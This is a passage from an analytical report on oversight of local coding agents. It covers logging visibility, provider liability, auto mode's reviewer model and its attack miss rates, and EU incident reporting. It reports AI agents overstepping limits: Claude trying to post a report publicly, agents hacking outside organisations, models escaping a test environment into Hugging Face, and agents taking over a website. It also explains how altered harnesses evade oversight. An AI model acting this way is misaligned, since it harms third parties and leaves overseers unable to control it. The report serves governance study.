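| Harness author | Only if the user shares them | Only if the user shares it | Only if the user shares it | No | Not normally |
| Employer | If it logs them | If it logs tool details | If it logs tool content or full requests | Those its own systems record | Yes with a Claude sign-in, otherwise only if it adds names |
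| Cloud host | Yes | Yes | What the harness sends back | Those on services it runs | The customer's cloud account |
| Plugin maker | If the plugin collects them | If the plugin collects it | If the plugin collects it | If the plugin looks for them | If the plugin can find it |
| User | Yes | Yes | Yes | Those she can find on her machine | Yes |

The employer can usually reconstruct an incident best, because it can examine the laptop and combine the agent's records with the logs of its own systems. But it has to turn on the logging beforehand. A model provider or cloud host may have the complete script for as long as it keeps the session's text, but it would need the customer's logs to find out what the script deleted. A developer working alone has only her own machine and the logs of the services she uses.

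Good records do little to stop an incident. Claude Code sends log events to the collector every five seconds by default, and the employer's own software then has to detect the danger and raise an alarm, by which time the invoice script could have finished. To prevent the deletion, the employer would need a rule or hook that blocks the command, or a storage account that doesn't let the developer's credentials delete invoices.

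A plugin's hook could also block a command before it runs. The company that runs the model can withhold the next tool call, and when the model is on a cloud platform, that company is the cloud host rather than the provider. When Anthropic wanted to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from Bedrock on 12 June, citing a US export control directive, it had to ask Amazon to revoke access, according to InfoQ.

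Once the script is running, the user can end the process on her machine. If she isn't there, the employer can revoke the storage credentials, and the script's next attempt to delete an invoice should fail.

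## How much a provider should see and answer for

After an agent destroys something, people may expect the provider to explain what happened, change its product or pay for the damage. Providers, researchers and regulators disagree about how far those duties go when the provider can't see the machine where the damage happened, and about whether the provider should see more.

### Responsibility for unseen actions

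Providers use one argument in practice more often than they defend it in print. For example, Anthropic asks users to accept responsibility before their first interactive session in `bypassPermissions` mode. In full, the argument could run like this:

1. A company should answer for an action only if it could have known about the action and controlled it.
2. In a local session, commands run on the user's machine under settings the user or an employer can change, and the provider learns only what the harness sends back.
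3. The provider therefore shouldn't answer for what the commands do.

The argument is strongest when the danger depends on something the provider couldn't have found out. For example, a developer might tell the agent to delete last year's orders because she believes her client agreed to it on the phone. If she misunderstood the client, the agent still did what she asked, and the provider couldn't have discovered the mistake by monitoring her laptop.

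But the first premise is too strong if it requires the provider to be able to observe each action. A carmaker answers for faulty brakes without watching anyone drive, because it designed the brakes and could test them. Similarly, Anthropic chose to turn auto mode on by default and leave the sandbox off. It knows from its own tests that auto mode's reviewer misses some harmful actions, so it can foresee that some users will lose files, even if it never learns which users.

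The second premise leaves out the provider's part in the action. Its model wrote the command and could have refused to. With automated review, the provider can also stop a command that has already reached the user's machine. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

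A provider that can refuse a command isn't responsible for every bad outcome, because a harmful command can look just like a harmless one. The provider is more responsible if it had a warning, such as when the conversation showed that a folder held the only copy of a family's photos.

Holding providers responsible only for what they saw would also reward them for collecting less data and deleting it sooner, because they would then answer for less. Customers who chose zero data retention for privacy would have the weakest claim against the provider.

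It makes more sense to divide responsibility by who made the choice that led to the harm. The developer answers for misunderstanding her client, and the provider answers for a reviewer that lets an obviously destructive command through. If she turned off all permission checks after a clear warning, she bears more responsibility, though the provider still answers for a model that deletes files nobody asked it to touch.

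Who has to pay for harm is a separate legal question. The EU shelved planned AI liability rules that would have made it easier to hold providers accountable for it. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit says "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible if a model hacks a website after its provider has sold the tool.

### Collecting evidence of effects

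Others argue that providers should see more. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2024) assessed three ways to make agents easier to follow: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They wanted monitoring and logs to cover an agent's use of outside tools and the delayed effects of its actions. They also discussed the implications for privacy and the concentration of power.

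In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt argues that developers and regulators should prioritize visibility, and notes that developers can build agents that automatically record their own activities. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers store complete activity logs for a set period, and longer if an investigation needs them or the agent works where incidents are more likely or more severe. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests that preserving all the relevant evidence may require continuous monitoring.

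Anthropic also calls for more monitoring of agents after release. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations during tests, a European Commission official similarly said the incidents showed the need for "the necessary monitoring activities by the developers", according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

Applied to a local coding agent, the argument is:

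1. A provider should find out when its agent causes serious harm, so that it can prevent a repeat.
2. Harm consists of effects, such as lost files, and the model requests may contain no sign of them.
3. The provider can change the harness to record more effects, and it can compare them across many customers.
4. The provider should therefore collect more.

When Claude Code's stop command was faulty, for example, the model traffic would have looked normal. Anthropic could have noticed the fault if the harness had checked whether the process was still running and sent Anthropic a count of failed stops.

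But that count would not include commands or file names, so the example supports collecting a few well-chosen signals rather than a full record of the machine. A full record would be very intrusive. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so the record would cover about half of a typical working week. It could include clients' names, passwords typed into commands, and files belonging to people who never agreed to have them collected.

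A central store of such records would also attract thieves. Removing names would reduce the risk, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. And a few companies would hold detailed information about the workings and weaknesses of much of the world's software.

The extra data would also be least reliable in the cases that worry people most, because a criminal can alter the harness to report nothing, while honest users would still send everything.

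The user or employer could do the monitoring instead, as they do with the OpenTelemetry export and would under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. As a compromise on sharing, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes that an incident report can contain redacted logs, but that the companies involved should be ready to give investigators more complete ones.

Local monitoring works well for accidents such as the deleted invoices, because the company wants to know what happened, but it works badly when the user is the attacker, who won't report himself. A company also can't tell whether the same fault is affecting many others, and a developer working alone may not have a collector.

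Better records are therefore easier to justify than more central collection. Providers already receive the model traffic, which Anthropic used to find the misuse campaigns described earlier. A few counts may be enough to detect faults in the harness. To help reconstruct a single incident, the harness could save a fuller record on the user's own disk, such as a list of the files each shell command changed. A developer working alone would then have evidence she could choose to share.

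### What open source adds

Whatever a provider collects, users may want to check it. The argument for open-source harnesses has three steps:

1. People should be able to check what a program on their machine sends to other companies.
2. They can do this much more thoroughly if they can read the program's source code.
3. Providers should therefore publish the source code of their harnesses.

xAI and Z.ai did this after users discovered undisclosed uploads. The argument is sound, although publishing the source code leaves the problems described earlier, such as confirming that the installed program matches it.

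Open source is less helpful for overseeing users. Someone who can change the code can remove the permission prompts, delete the label that links requests into a session, or replace a tool result with invented text. The provider would still receive a well-formed request and might not notice the change.

Keeping the code closed doesn't prevent this, since Zechner altered Claude Code without an open licence. Controls that have to work against a dishonest user therefore belong on the model's server. For employees, they can also run on a laptop that the employer manages and the employee can't reconfigure.

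A provider could try to let only unmodified copies of its harness use the model. If that worked, users could still read the code, but they couldn't remove data collection they disliked and keep using the model. The provider would get more reliable reports, but users would lose much of the freedom that an open licence gives them.

### Deployment by successive defaults

A company that releases a new model usually tests it first and publishes the results. But an agent can also become more independent through a series of smaller changes. These are some of the changes in Claude Code and related Anthropic products:

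| Period | Change | Mainly decided by |
|---|---|---|
| August to December 2025 | Anthropic's own staff go from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3 | Users |
| October 2025 to January 2026 | The longest turns grow from under 25 minutes to over 45 | Users |
| Mid-2026 | The share of terminal users with a rule allowing shell commands grows by about 5 percentage points every five weeks | Users |
| August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default on Pro, Max and Team plans | Anthropic |
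| By November 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for most interactive terminal sessions on every plan | Anthropic |
| From late October 2026 | Anthropic plans auto mode as the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | Anthropic |

Together, these changes replace an agent that asked before most actions with one that can work for hours, often without a sandbox, while a second model reviews it. If a provider had proposed them as a single release, people might have demanded a thorough safety assessment. The worry is that nobody decided whether to make all of them together, because each one looked small or came from users.

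Anthropic concludes in its autonomy study that the model, the user and the product together determine how independently an agent works. Tests before a model's release therefore can't fully predict an agent's autonomy. Anthropic also says that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them, which could encourage people to give them more.

But Anthropic did review the largest of these steps. It says it spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The review included the tester study described earlier, attacks by outside companies, and an analysis of real sessions. Anthropic also introduced the new default in stages, starting with individual and Team plans to give administrators at larger customers time to consider it.

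One of the outside companies, Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had not seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Using unseen attacks makes the result more convincing than a test on examples Anthropic had studied, but the attacks were artificial, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

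The evidence from real sessions probably underrepresents business customers. Anthropic examined only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis, and business customers' data is excluded from training unless they opt in. Even so, Anthropic later extended the new default to them.

The review also compared rates of harm rather than totals. Among the flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was about 2.6 times as common with manual approval as with auto mode. If that ratio held for ordinary work, auto mode would increase total harm only if people ran more than 2.6 times as many sessions. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produced only about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). So auto mode may well have reduced total harm, although pull requests are a rough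 measure of how much an agent does.

Anthropic compared auto mode with people who approve nearly every prompt. Being safer than they are doesn't establish that an agent is safe enough to run unattended for hours. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't report how auto mode performs with and without the sandbox, or compare the current product with the more closely supervised 2025 version.

The claim that nobody made the decision is therefore too strong for auto mode, but it is more plausible for the combination of auto mode, longer sessions, background tasks and no sandbox. A provider could test that combination by periodically comparing its whole current setup with the one from a year earlier, instead of comparing each change only with the previous version.

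Going back to approving every action wouldn't be a good remedy. Anthropic argues against laws that require such approval because it would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but its tester study supports it. The company would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

### What the Code of Practice requires

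The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, this requirement covers incidents caused by developing or using a model. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part.

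Under the Code, a provider has to send a first report within a set time after it becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights

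The deadlines also apply if the provider has good reason to suspect that its model was involved. The provider has to update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days. It also has to keep its documentation of the incident for at least five years. Most mistakes by coding agents would fall below these thresholds, probably including the deleted invoices.

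Because the deadlines depend on when a provider becomes aware of an incident, a provider that sees less may report less. The Code limits this advantage by requiring providers to look for incidents. They have to monitor their models after release, including in their own products, which would include Claude Code and Codex. They also have to check sources such as police and media reports, and tell users how to report problems. The Code lists user feedback and "privacy-preserving logging" as example methods, so it doesn't require a provider to record everything on users' machines.

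The Code could also apply to gradual changes. Providers report to the EU's AI Office on each model's risks, and have to update the report if the model gains tools or its use changes in ways that seriously undermine their case that the risks are acceptable. The Code lists the level of human oversight as a possible source of risk, so a new permission default could matter. But it doesn't specify how many small changes together require an update. Providers must finish the update before releasing a deliberate change to a model, though a new default in the harness may not count as one.

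Providers normally have to update the report for their most capable models every six months anyway. They could use each update to assess the combined effect of all changes since the previous one. The public might not learn the result, because the full reports go to the AI Office and providers publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

### Reporting an incident from a local session

Suppose a contractor for a water company uses a coding agent on his own laptop to write a maintenance script. The script runs that night, wipes the database that controls the pumps, and permanently disrupts the supply system. Forty days later, the company's investigators trace the script to the agent and contact the provider, which now has two days to send its first report.

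| What the Code requires | What the provider may have |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | The time of the model requests, if it kept them, but not when the script ran |
| The harm and who suffered it | Only what the water company tells it |
| The chain of events | The script and the tool results from the session, if they still exist |
| The model involved | Possibly a record in the account's usage data |
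| The cause, including the model's inputs and outputs | The full text if it kept the session, and nothing under zero data retention |
| Related patterns, such as near misses | Similar cases that left signs in model traffic, metrics or feedback |

The provider can analyze the cause and any related patterns in a later report. It may still be unable to do so by then, because under many of the terms described earlier, it would have deleted the session after 30 days. The contractor's transcript or the water company's logs might be the only remaining evidence.

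The Code allows for such gaps. Providers report "to the best of their knowledge", note what they don't yet know, and remove information that other EU laws protect. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and compares this to the EU's rules on reporting data breaches. That should make providers more willing to report an incident they only partly understand.

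But the Code also recognises that a provider can't reconstruct everything after an incident, because the evidence is often scattered and may already be lost or overwritten. It calls for providers to have a system for tracking relevant information before an incident happens. For a local agent, that system can't rely only on the provider's own short-lived copy, so the provider also needs to give users and employers a quick way to preserve their records and send them in.

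Oversight is easier when one company builds both the model and the harness, because a single regulator can examine both. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office oversees advanced models and AI systems built by the same company as the model. National authorities are generally responsible for other systems, so if an independent harness running Claude caused the damage, the investigation could involve more than one authority. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, including some about how providers monitor their models after release.

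The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may also apply to faults in the harness. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, as Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* explains. If a coding agent counts as such a product, an attack on a hole in its sandbox could trigger this duty even when the model worked correctly.

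The incidents that have tested the AI Act so far were of a different kind. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this under the Act, but that similar future incidents may not be covered. Four EU lawmakers say the rules don't apply during research and testing, while the Commission says it can enforce them from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. That dispute matters less for Claude Code and Codex, which are already on the market.

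At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. In September, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about agents that had taken over DseWiki, a German website for developers, but declined to say when the report arrived.

The public learned the details of that case from four outside researchers. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that they counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. They could count them because the agents had left their messages on a website others could read. When an agent damages files on a private laptop, outsiders have no such record, and the provider may never hear about it unless the user or an employer reports it.
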